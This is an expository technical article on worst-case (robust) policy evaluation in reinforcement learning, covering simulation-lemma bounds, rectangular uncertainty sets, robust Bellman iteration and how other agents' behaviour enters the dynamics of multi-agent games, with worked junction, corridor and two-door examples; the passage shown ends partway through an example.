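# Worst-case policy evaluation for safe multi-agent learning

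## Policies, models and the cost of a wrong model

Robust policy evaluation judges a decision rule by how badly it could do. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual test is to run such a program in one model of its environment, often a simulator, and average its reward. A robust evaluation instead considers a set of models, any of which might be the true one, and finds the lowest average reward the program would get in any of them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates the field's growth to the mid-2000s, and much of the theory since then concerns a single decision-maker.

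Worst-case evaluation is appealing where several learning programs share a space, as driverless cars or warehouse robots do. Each program's environment includes the others, which may behave differently in the real world than they did in the simulator. But a cautious program often earns less reward when nothing goes wrong.

### Evaluating a policy in one model

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the current situation completely enough that nothing earlier matters for what happens next. In each state the decision-maker, or *agent*, takes an *action*, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. The *transition kernel*, or dynamics, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A row of the kernel is the list of these probabilities for one state and one action.

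A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Grand-Clément proves that when the kernel is known and there are finitely many states and actions, some policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises does as well as any other, including policies that use everything the agent has seen so far.

To compare policies one needs a single number, and the usual choice is the *discounted return*,

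r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A policy that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 in this case, and people often read 1/(1−γ) as the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead.

The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted return of a policy that starts in state s. Ordinary *policy evaluation* means computing V for a given policy and a given kernel. It comes down to one equation per state:

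V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here r(s) and P(s′ | s) are the expected reward and the next-state probabilities, averaged over the policy's choice of action, and the sum runs over next states. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. One can solve these linear equations directly for a small problem, or iteratively for a larger one, by starting from any guess and repeatedly substituting the latest estimate into the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

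*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example that can be solved by hand. A corridor has a left, a middle and a right cell. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under the policy "always move right", the middle cell's value satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.976. The left cell, one step further away, has value 0.857.

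Both answers depend on the 0.8, which in practice an engineer estimates from logged data or writes into a simulator. The single kernel that results is the *nominal model*, and a policy's expected return in it is the *nominal return*. Policies are normally trained in the nominal model too.

### The junction example

Two robots, A and B, approach the same junction, and A must choose between "go" and "detour". If A goes and B yields, A passes and earns 10. They collide only if A goes and B does not yield, in which case A loses 50. If A detours, it earns 4 whatever B does.

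In the nominal model, B fails to yield with probability 0.05. "Go" is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so ordinary evaluation ranks it well above the detour, whose value is certain. If the probability is q instead, "go" is worth 10 − 60q, so each percentage point added to q lowers its value by 0.6.

To say how wrong a nominal model is, one needs a distance between probability distributions. *Total variation (TV) distance* is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

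TV(p, p̂) = ½ Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)|

The total variation (TV) distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Suppose B fails to yield 8% of the time. The true probabilities of passing and colliding are then 0.92 and 0.08, compared with 0.95 and 0.05 in the nominal model. The TV distance between the two distributions is 0.03, and the true value of "go" is 5.2.

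### What a small error can cost

In a single encounter, a small error in the model causes a modest error in the value. Over thousands of steps, errors can accumulate because each step starts from wherever the last one left the agent. The simulation lemma, the standard result on how large the error in the value can become, goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They needed it to study exploration, specifically how much of an environment an agent must sample before a policy planned on its own rough model is good enough.

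Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the rewards are known exactly, and that every row of the nominal kernel P̂ is within TV distance ε of the true kernel P. Let V and V̂ be the values of the same policy under P and P̂. Subtracting one evaluation equation from the other and regrouping gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V̂(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the fresh error from one wrong step. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so moving a share ε of the probability can change their average by at most ε/(1−γ). The second sum is the error inherited from later steps, and it cannot exceed the largest gap over all states; call that gap D. So D ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D yields

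D ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

The bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1 because 1−γ is squared in the denominator. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a single wrong step can lose all the reward that would have followed, and the other because there are about 1/(1−γ) steps on which to go wrong.

A policy that earns 1 per step forever with γ = 0.99 has a nominal value of 100. If the true environment has a 1% chance per step of sending the agent to a state it can never leave and where it earns nothing, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.25. An error of one percentage point in the transition kernel therefore roughly halves the return. With γ = 0.9, the same error reduces the value only from 10 to 9.17.

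The lemma's ceiling on the loss in this case is 99, about twice what actually happens. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the slack to the recursion in the proof, which charges a new ε at every step as though probability that has already gone astray could go astray again. They tracked instead how much the two distributions over states still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1−ε)ᵗ, and arrived at a bound that no one can improve:

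D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

The environment with the trap is their example of a case that meets this bound exactly. The table shows how the two bounds diverge for γ = 0.99 as the trap becomes more likely.

| Chance of falling, per step | True value | Actual loss (equals the tight bound) | Ceiling from the original lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.25 | 49.75 | 99 |
| 2% | 33.6 | 66.4 | 198 |
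| 5% | 16.8 | 83.2 | 495 |

From the third row on, the original bound exceeds the whole nominal value, so it is uninformative. The tight bound still allows a large loss. As Lobel and Parr point out, a model error acts like a heavier discount, and once ε is as large as 1−γ, roughly half the value is at risk. A more far-sighted agent reaches that point with a smaller error.

An agent trained to pick the best policy in the nominal model may overestimate that policy's value by up to D and underestimate the truly optimal policy's value by up to D. Lobel and Parr therefore bound the agent's loss relative to the true optimum at 2D.

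Both bounds are also pessimistic because they assume the same ε everywhere. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that the exact gap is the discounted sum of the one-step errors along the path the policy actually takes. Errors in states the policy never visits therefore add nothing to the gap, while an error at a junction that a robot crosses every minute adds to it every minute. γ and ε don't reflect how often the policy visits each state, which is one reason to compute the particular policy's lowest return over a stated set of kernels, as robust evaluation does, instead of relying on a general-purpose bound.

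### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for more than one agent is the *Markov game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the stochastic game. All agents see a shared state and act at the same time. The kernel becomes P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), so the next state depends on everyone's action. Each agent i receives its own reward, which may also depend on what the others do. We denote agent i's policy by πᵢ, the policies of all the others by π₋ᵢ, and agent i's expected discounted return by Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

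A *best response* is a policy that does as well as possible for agent i while the others keep theirs fixed:

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent and each with its own independent randomness, in which everybody is playing a best response at once. No agent can gain by changing alone:

Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative π′ᵢ

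A *coarse correlated equilibrium* relaxes the independence. A joint policy σ draws all the actions together, as a traffic light coordinates drivers, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow some policy of its own:

Vᵢ(σ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative π′ᵢ

The game of chicken shows the difference, with payoffs from Garrido-Merchán. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 6 each; if one goes straight and the other swerves, they get 7 and 2; if both go straight, they get 0 each. In one Nash equilibrium the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, in another they swap roles, and in a third each swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 4.67. Suppose instead that half the time a signal tells both to swerve, and otherwise it tells one driver, picked at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. If both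 obey, each expects 5.25. A driver who ignored the signal while the other obeyed would expect 5 from always swerving and 5.25 from always going straight, so neither gains by ignoring it. Together they expect 10.5, compared with 9.33 in the best Nash equilibrium.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) note in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that a discounted game with finitely many states and actions always has a Nash equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Their main result is that even a coarse correlated equilibrium of that kind is intractable to compute in general, with as few as two players who take turns. In one-shot games, by contrast, Garrido-Merchán explains that play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria whenever each agent learns to do about as well, on average, as its best fixed action in hindsight. Outside special classes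 of game, such learning is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium.

A wrong model is a harder problem when there are several learners, because each one's environment includes the others, whose behaviour can change. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the right choice against an opponent who always plays rock but stops being right as soon as the opponent learns. Researchers call this the moving target problem. It affects evaluation as much as training. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the physical environment do not. At the junction, B's 5% describes B's current policy. If A detours often enough, a B that is still learning may find that it loses nothing by failing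 to yield, and the 5% that A's engineers measured then goes out of date even though the road and A's software haven't changed.

A small error in the physical model can have a large effect in a game, even with no further learning. A lone agent is partly protected because, at the point where its best action switches, both actions are worth the same to it, so choosing the wrong one near that point loses it almost nothing. But in a game, one agent may be indifferent between two actions that give another agent very different payoffs. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, constructed a game between a fisherman and law enforcement in which one parameter governs the dynamics. The equilibrium they computed leaves the fisherman unpunished when the parameter is 0.051, but at 0.049 the fisherman ends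 up losing the licence.

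## The worst-case value of a fixed policy

Robust evaluation starts from an *uncertainty set*, written 𝒫, which contains every transition kernel that the evaluator is willing to treat as possible. Let R(π, P) be the expected discounted return of policy π when the dynamics are P. The *robust value* of π is

inf over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

where "inf", short for infimum, means the greatest number that none of the returns falls below. Grand-Clément shows that if 𝒫 includes its own boundary, some kernel in 𝒫 attains this number, so one can speak of a worst kernel and read "inf" as "minimum". There may be several worst kernels, because the dynamics in states that the policy never reaches make no difference to its return.

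Evaluators typically build the set around the nominal model. They let each row of the kernel differ from the nominal row by up to some distance, the *radius*, and they can choose a smaller radius for transitions that appear often in the data. At the junction, take TV as the distance and call the radius ρ. The probability that B fails to yield can then be as high as 0.05 + ρ, and that is the worst case for "go":

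10 − 60 × (0.05 + ρ) = 7 − 60ρ

"Go" therefore has a robust value of 5.2 at ρ = 0.03 and 1 at ρ = 0.10. The detour always yields 4, so it has the higher robust value once ρ exceeds 0.05.

### Scoring one policy and searching for the best

Robust evaluation computes this score for a policy that someone has already chosen. Robust optimisation searches for the policy with the highest score:

sup over π of inf over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

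where "sup" is the counterpart of "inf" for maximisation. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, call the two tasks policy evaluation and policy improvement, and treat evaluation as a step within improvement. It also has uses of its own. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, mention researchers who compared two existing screening guidelines for colorectal cancer by their worst-case cost. Nobody had to find an optimal guideline to do that. Likewise, a safety assessor can score a finished policy without knowing how its developers trained it.

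Each policy has its own worst kernel, so one can't infer from two robust values which policy does better in most of the set. With ρ = 0.06, the probability q that B fails to yield can be anything from 0 to 0.11. "Go" beats the detour whenever q is below 0.10, but its robust value is only 3.4, and the detour ranks higher because of the values of q between 0.10 and 0.11.

### When the robust value is a floor

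The case for using robust evaluation as a safety tool is a short argument with three premises:

1. The real dynamics lie in the uncertainty set.
2. The evaluator has computed the robust value correctly.
3. Return measures what we care about.

If all three premises hold, the policy will do at least as well in reality as its robust value, because the lowest value in a set can't exceed any other value in it. Any disagreement about a particular guarantee therefore has to be about the premises.

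The guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that the real dynamics lie in the set. Suppose engineers evaluate "go" with ρ = 0.03 and report a floor of 5.2. If B actually fails to yield 12% of the time, "go" is worth only 2.8, and a more careful computation would not have revealed the problem. The floor can still hold when the true kernel is outside the set. If B fails to yield 1% of the time, the true kernel is outside the set, at distance 0.04 from the nominal one, but "go" is worth 9.4, which is above the floor.

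When the set comes from data, nobody can be certain that it contains the true kernel, but a statistician can often say how likely it is. Grand-Clément gives the corresponding form of the guarantee. Suppose that the true kernel P⁰ is fixed and that the evaluator builds 𝒫 from random observations of it. Let π be the policy with the highest robust value over 𝒫, and let z be that value. Then

Pr( R(π, P⁰) ≥ z ) ≥ Pr( P⁰ ∈ 𝒫 )

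If the procedure for building the set captures the true kernel in 95% of possible datasets, the floor holds in at least 95% of them. The one-line proof, which Grand-Clément leaves as an exercise, is that z is the policy's minimum value over the kernels in 𝒫, so z cannot exceed the policy's value under P⁰ whenever 𝒫 contains P⁰. This holds for any policy, even one that developers picked after looking at the data, because whether the set contains P⁰ does not depend on the policy. Ordinary testing lacks this advantage, since the policy that scores best on a dataset tends to have a score above its true value. The guarantee still assumes that one can compute z from the set, and estimating z from samples adds further error.

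The direction of an error in computing the robust value matters more than its size. An underestimate is still a lower bound on the policy's return, though a looser one, but an overestimate may not be. Trying a few hundred kernels from the set and reporting the lowest return gives an upper bound on the robust value, because an untried kernel may be worse.

Return can also be the wrong thing to measure because it is averaged over runs. With q = 0.08, "go" has an average return of 5.2, but eight crossings in a hundred still end in a loss of 50. Harm that the reward function leaves out also needs separate limits.

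### Rectangular uncertainty sets

The junction has only one uncertain row. A realistic environment may have thousands, and finding a worst kernel means choosing all of them jointly. This is much easier if one can choose them row by row or state by state.

An uncertainty set 𝒫 is *s-rectangular* if the rows for each state can vary independently of the rows for every other state. Formally, 𝒫 is the Cartesian product of one set 𝒫ₛ per state, where 𝒫ₛ contains the possible rows for state s. Equivalently, any kernel that takes its rows in some states from one kernel in 𝒫 and its rows in all other states from another also belongs to 𝒫. An uncertainty set is *sa-rectangular* if rows can vary independently even between actions in the same state. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore s-rectangular, but the converse is false.

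An example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes shows how much the choice between s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets can matter. An agent keeps returning to a room with two doors, and each round trip takes two steps. One door leads to a reward of 1 and the other leads to nothing, but the evaluator doesn't know which is which. The policy being evaluated chooses a door at random on each visit, with equal probability, so it picks the good door half the time in either case. With γ = 0.9, its robust value is 2.37. The set of these two possibilities is s-rectangular because only the room has uncertain transition probabilities. It is not sa-rectangular because what lies behind one door determines what lies behind the other. The smallest sa-rectangular set that contains both possibilities also contains a kernel in which both doors lead to nothing, so the robust value over that set is 0.

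A set can fail to be s-rectangular when one cause affects several states. Goyal and Grand-Clement describe a process with two states that share a single unknown row. If that row depends, for example, on whether the road is wet, the road is either wet in both states or dry in both. The smallest s-rectangular set that contains these kernels also includes kernels in which the road is wet in one state and dry in the other.

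Satia and Lave studied the first robust Markov decision processes in 1973, using uncertainty sets now called sa-rectangular, and noticed that these processes resemble Shapley's stochastic games. In 2005 Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to compute optimal policies efficiently for sa-rectangular sets. Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory to s-rectangular sets in 2013 and proved that the general problem is intractable.

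### The adversary's decision problem

With an s-rectangular set, one can recast robust evaluation as an ordinary Markov decision process. The policy stays fixed, and an imaginary opponent, the *adversary*, chooses the dynamics. Nobody in the real environment needs to wish the agent harm, since the adversary is only a way of organising the minimisation. Its decision problem has these parts:

- The states are the same as in the original problem.
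- In state s, an "action" of the adversary is a choice of rows from 𝒫ₛ.
- The next state is drawn from those rows, averaged over the actions that the policy might take.
- The adversary's reward is the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed.

A rule that assigns the adversary a choice of rows in each state is the same as a kernel in 𝒫. Grand-Clément proves that the adversary's value under such a rule is minus the agent's value under the corresponding kernel. The adversary's best rule is therefore a worst kernel, and any method for solving ordinary decision processes will find it. Standard results about those processes also imply that the adversary gains nothing by randomising or remembering the past, and that a single kernel is worst from every starting state.

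Without rectangularity, an ordinary decision process can't model the adversary's problem, because it can't represent how the adversary's choice in one state limits its options in another. Grand-Clément observes that the policy and the kernel play similar roles in the formula for the return. Finding the best policy for a known kernel is easy because the action in each state can be chosen independently, and rectangularity lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities in each state independently too.

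### The robust Bellman operator

Robust evaluation uses the ordinary evaluation equation with a minimum in front:

(Tv)(s) = min over 𝒫ₛ of Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

The sum runs over actions a and next states s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a. T, the *robust Bellman operator* for the policy π, turns an estimate v of the values of all states into a new estimate. If the set is sa-rectangular, one can minimise over each action's row separately and then average the results.

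The operator T is a contraction, meaning that if two estimates differ by at most D in every state, they differ by at most γD after T is applied once to both. Applying T repeatedly therefore converges from any starting point to the only estimate that T leaves unchanged, which gives the robust value from each state. After t rounds, the largest error is at most γᵗ times its initial size. Guaranteeing a 100-fold reduction in error takes 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 459 with γ = 0.99. Another method alternates between picking the worst rows for the current values and solving the ordinary evaluation equations exactly for the resulting kernel. Grand-Clément proves the same error bound for that method.

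T is also monotone, meaning that if one estimate is no higher than another in any state, this remains true after T is applied to both. Because of this, if no reward is negative, an evaluator can start from zero in every state and the estimates will rise towards the robust value without exceeding it. The evaluator can then stop after any round and still have a valid floor. Starting from a high estimate and stopping early may give a number that is too high.

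### The total variation backup

Researchers call one application of the operator to a single state a *backup*. For an sa-rectangular set built from TV distance with radius ρ, the minimisation inside the backup is simple enough to do by hand. For each action:

1. Compute what each next state is worth, r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′).
2. Find the next state that is worth least.
3. Move probability ρ to it. Take this from the next state that is worth most, and if that runs out, continue with the next best.
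4. Average the worths with the new probabilities.

Moving probability from the best outcome to the worst lowers the average by the amount moved times the difference in their worth. If the best outcome has probability at least ρ, the robust average is the nominal average minus ρ × (highest worth − lowest worth). "Go" has a nominal value of 7 and outcomes worth 10 and −50, so its robust value is 7 − 60ρ, as before.

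We can apply the full procedure over several steps to the three-cell corridor from the first section, where each move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8. γ stays at 0.9, and every row can vary by up to ρ = 0.1. From the left cell, the worst outcome is to stay there, so the chance of success drops to 0.7. From the middle cell, slipping back to the left is worse than standing still, so the worst kernel sends the agent backwards with probability 0.1. The values start at zero and develop as follows.

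| Round | Middle cell | Left cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.639 |
| 4 | 0.917 | 0.732 |
| Fixed point (robust value) | 0.943 | 0.814 |
| Nominal value, for comparison | 0.976 | 0.857 |

The nominal model has no backward slips, but a TV set allows them because it lets probability move to any state. An evaluator who knows that the agent can only advance or stay put should restrict the set to those moves, which raises the robust values to 0.959 and 0.828. Some other distances impose such a restriction by definition. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) studies sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. It proves that the worst kernel multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that is larger for next states of lower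 value, so a transition with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero.

For large problems, even the sorting in the TV backup takes time. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a faster formula that subtracts a penalty from the ordinary backup. In the TV case, the penalty is γρ times the gap between the highest and lowest state values. The formula ignores the fact that probabilities can't be negative, and they accept that this may bring absurd models into the set. At the junction, this would mean applying 7 − 60ρ even beyond ρ = 0.95, the point at which B never yields. The true robust value stays at −50 from there on, while the formula gives lower values that no outcome could produce. Its error is always on the low side, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

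The shortcut makes policy updates faster. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, the computation needed for one update grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. For a general convex sa-rectangular set, it grows with the fourth power. With 1,000 states, the two differ by a factor of about a million.

### What fails without rectangularity

Iterating the robust Bellman operator still converges when 𝒫 isn't rectangular. But the operator minimizes over each state's rows separately, so its fixed point is the robust value over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains 𝒫, which can be far below the worst-case value over 𝒫.

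Another of Grand-Clément's examples is a process with two states and no decisions. It earns 1 when it stays in the same state and 0 when it moves. From either state, it goes to the first state with unknown probability λ and to the second with probability 1 − λ. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the first state, the worst λ is about 0.47 and the robust value is 4.99. The operator, however, uses λ = 0 in the first state and λ = 1 in the second, so the process alternates forever and earns nothing, which gives a correct but useless lower bound of 0. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, note a similar problem in robust optimisation, where the usual iterative method gives only a bound on the best robust value and a policy that is too conservative.

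Computing the exact robust value over a general set is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions one can check quickly. No fast algorithm is known for any such problem. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Given n points and some one-way links between them, is there a tour that visits each point exactly once and ends where it began? The proof turns this question into a robust evaluation:

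1. Make each point a state. There are no decisions, and the process earns 1 each time it is at the starting point and 0 elsewhere.
2. Let the uncertainty set contain every kernel that uses only the given links and in which the probabilities of the transitions into each point also add up to 1.
3. The adversary now wants to keep the process away from the starting point for as long as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities forces the process to spend equal time at all the points it keeps visiting, so the average time between visits to the start is at most n steps.
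4. Because of discounting, coming back a step early adds more to the return than coming back a step late takes away. The adversary therefore does best if every round trip takes exactly n steps, which gives a return of 1/(1−γⁿ).

Only a tour of all n points allows round trips of exactly n steps every time, so the robust value is 1/(1−γⁿ) if a tour exists and higher if none does. For ten points and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.54. Anyone with a fast, exact method for robust evaluation could use it to decide whether a tour exists. The problem is hard because the condition on incoming probabilities links the rows of different states. Without it, the adversary could choose each row separately and the problem would be easy.

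Grand-Clément shows that if only the rewards are uncertain, the return is linear in them, and evaluation can be efficient without rectangularity. If the transition kernel is uncertain, the return is no longer linear in the unknown quantities, because the kernel affects the return through every later step.

The hardness result means that no algorithm can reach high accuracy in time that grows only modestly with the number of correct digits, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Li and colleagues offer two algorithms that work within this limit. One is a randomised search that finds the true worst case but is slow. The other is faster, but its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular.

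Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which a fixed-point equation of this kind gives the correct value whatever the rewards are. Some other sets work if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but for each of these there is a rectangular set that gives every policy the same robust value as the original set does, so the more elaborate set adds no information about the policy. Relaxing rectangularity to get a less conservative value therefore usually means giving up the simple iteration.

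In robust optimisation, a further difficulty is that the best policy may need memory. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Grand-Clément proves that if an s-rectangular set is convex and includes its boundary, some policy that depends only on the current state has the highest possible robust value. This policy may have to randomise unless the set is sa-rectangular. He also proves that, under the same conditions, some policy and kernel are best responses to each other, as in a Nash equilibrium.

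When those conditions fail, an agent with memory can do better. In the room with two doors, suppose that exactly one door is good and stays good. No memoryless policy has a higher robust value than the coin flip, at 2.37. An agent that flips a coin on its first visit, learns from the result which door is good, and uses that door from then on has a robust value of 4.29. The set in this example is s-rectangular but not convex, because it contains two kernels and no mixtures of them. Memory can also help when the dynamics of different states are linked, since what an agent observes in one state may tell it about the dynamics in another.

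### Fixed and changing dynamics

The definition of the robust value assumes that the same kernel from the set applies at every step. Real dynamics can drift, for example as tyres wear or the weather changes. The adversary could instead be allowed to pick a new kernel at each step, which can only lower the robust value or leave it unchanged.

If the policy depends only on the current state and the set is rectangular, letting the dynamics vary over time leaves the worst-case value unchanged, because the adversary has a best rule that does not vary over time. A floor computed for fixed dynamics therefore also holds for dynamics that change at every step, provided they stay within the set. If the set is sa-rectangular, the floor also covers dynamics that respond to the action the agent has just taken. If the set is only s-rectangular, the adversary must commit to its rows before the agent randomly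 chooses an action. In the coin-flip example, an adversary that could see which door the agent had picked would always put nothing behind it, and the robust value would fall from 2.37 to 0.

Memory also stops helping when the dynamics can change. If the good door can switch between visits, the agent can't rely on what it learned last time, so it can do no better than the coin flip.

For a set that isn't rectangular, assuming that the dynamics stay fixed can greatly change the robust value. In the process with two states, the robust value is 4.99 if λ is unknown but constant. If λ can alternate between 0 and 1, the process can move at every step and earn nothing, so the robust value is 0, as in the rectangular calculation. An evaluator who uses links between states to justify a higher lower bound therefore needs a reason to believe that the dynamics won't change between steps.

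## Other agents as part of the dynamics

An agent's dynamics can change because of worn tyres, bad weather, or another agent acting differently from how it acted in the simulator. In each case, some next states become more likely and others less. Worst-case evaluation over kernels can therefore also cover unexpected behaviour by a partner, meaning any other agent in the environment, whether or not it cooperates. It does so only under certain conditions, which several realistic kinds of partner break.

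### The induced kernel

Let A be the agent under evaluation and B its partner. The physical kernel P(s′ | s, a, b) gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Suppose that B follows a fixed policy μ, so that it takes action b in state s with probability μ(b | s). Averaging over B's actions gives the *induced kernel*, which describes the dynamics that A faces:

P_μ(s′ | s, a) = Σ μ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

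The sum runs over B's actions. With several partners, b is the list of all their actions. The induced kernel is an ordinary single-agent kernel in which B is one more source of randomness. The junction example already works this way. Its physics is deterministic, since a collision happens exactly when A goes and B doesn't yield, and the nominal 5% describes B's policy.

Suppose the evaluator doesn't know μ but can name a set of policies that B might follow. Each policy induces one kernel, and these kernels form an uncertainty set. The robust value of A's policy over that set is the lowest return it could get against any of the named partner policies. This result is exact, assuming that B chooses its action based only on the current state, that the state includes everything B reacts to, and that B affects A's reward only through the next state.

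### How far a partner can move the kernel

An evaluator may know only that B's policy is within some TV distance ε of the policy μ̂ that B followed in the simulator. The distance between the two induced rows is then

½ Σ | Σ [μ(b | s) − μ̂(b | s)] P(s′ | s, a, b) |

where the outer sum runs over next states and the inner one over B's actions. Taking the absolute value inside the inner sum can only increase the result. The probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b) then add up to 1 for each b, which leaves ½ Σ |μ(b | s) − μ̂(b | s)|, the TV distance between the policies. So a change of ε in the partner's policy moves the induced kernel by at most ε.

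At the junction, the two distances are equal because B's two actions lead to different outcomes when A goes. If B fails to yield 8% of the time instead of 5%, both B's policy and A's kernel move by 0.03. The kernel moves less when different actions can have the same result. If A's brakes prevented half of the collisions, the same change in B's policy would move the kernel by only 0.015.

Small changes in partners' policies add up across partners and over time. If ten partners act independently and each changes its policy by 0.01, their joint policy changes by at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. In the first section, a 1% chance per step of falling into a trap halved the return with γ = 0.99. A partner that does something unusual in one step out of a hundred can have the same effect.

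The converse of the bound is false, since a kernel within ε of the nominal one may not correspond to anything B could do. Suppose the junction model also contains a state, worth −200, in which A has driven off the road, and B can't cause this. A TV set with radius 0.03 still allows 0.03 of the probability to move to that state, which lowers the robust value of "go" from 5.2 to 0.7. This is a valid lower bound, but it is lower than necessary. The evaluator can avoid this by applying the TV backup to B's actions instead of to next states. It computes A's expected value for each action of B, then moves ε of B's probability from the action that is best for A to the one that is worst.

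### Who sees what before acting

If B acts at the same time as A, it chooses without knowing A's action, so one distribution μ(· | s) determines the rows for all of A's actions in that state. The uncertainty set is s-rectangular, provided B's behaviour in one state doesn't restrict its behaviour in another. If B sees A's action first, it can respond to each action separately, with probabilities μ(b | s, a), and the set is sa-rectangular.

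Suppose B decides which door has the reward behind it in the two-door room from Grand-Clément's notes. A's guaranteed chance of success then depends on whether B has to choose before A does. If A picks the left door with probability x and B has to choose first, the guarantee is the smaller of x and 1 − x. This is highest at x = 1/2, where A succeeds half the time whatever B does, and it is 0 if A never randomises. If B can wait until A has picked a door, the guarantee is 0 for every policy.

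Randomising helps here because B's most harmful action depends on what A does. It doesn't help at the junction, where failing to yield hurts "go" and makes no difference to the detour. Grand-Clément also proves that the number of actions A needs to mix in a state is at most the dimension of the set of possible rows in that state, plus one. If the partner has m actions and acts at the same time as A, then A never needs to mix more than m of its own.

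A partner may also have to act before it sees the current state, perhaps because its sensor data arrive late. If it can prepare a separate response for each state, the delay doesn't change the worst case. If it must choose one behaviour for all states at once, the rows are linked and the set isn't rectangular. A's best policy may then have to change over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy that uses the same probabilities at every step guarantees 3/10, while one that changes them after the first step guarantees 5/16.

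### Two ways to draw the set

So far the physics has been exact and only the partner has been uncertain. Most work on robust Markov games starts from the opposite case, where the partner's policy is given and the physics is uncertain. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025), for instance, all agents first act, and the next state is then drawn from an arbitrary row in a set specific to their joint action. A's robust value is found by taking a separate worst case for each of B's actions and averaging them under B's policy.

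In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024) first average the nominal physics over the other agents' policies to get the induced kernel. For each state and each of the agent's own actions, they then draw a ball of a given radius around the corresponding row of the kernel. They call the result a *fictitious uncertainty set*. If a signal coordinates the agents, the average uses the other agents' behavior conditional on the agent's own action. In the game of chicken from the first section, a driver told to swerve faces an opponent who swerves with probability 2/3, while a driver told to go straight faces an opponent who always swerves.

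The order of averaging and minimising matters. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two next states, worth 0 and 1, and two equally likely joint actions, each of which leads with certainty to one of them. Let the radius be 1/2:

1. With a ball around each joint action, the worst case for the action that leads to the better state moves half its probability to the worse one, which leaves 1/2. The other action already leads to the worse state and stays at 0. The average is 1/4.
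2. With a ball around the average, the starting point is a probability of 1/2 for each state. The worst case moves the entire half from the better state to the worse one, which leaves 0.

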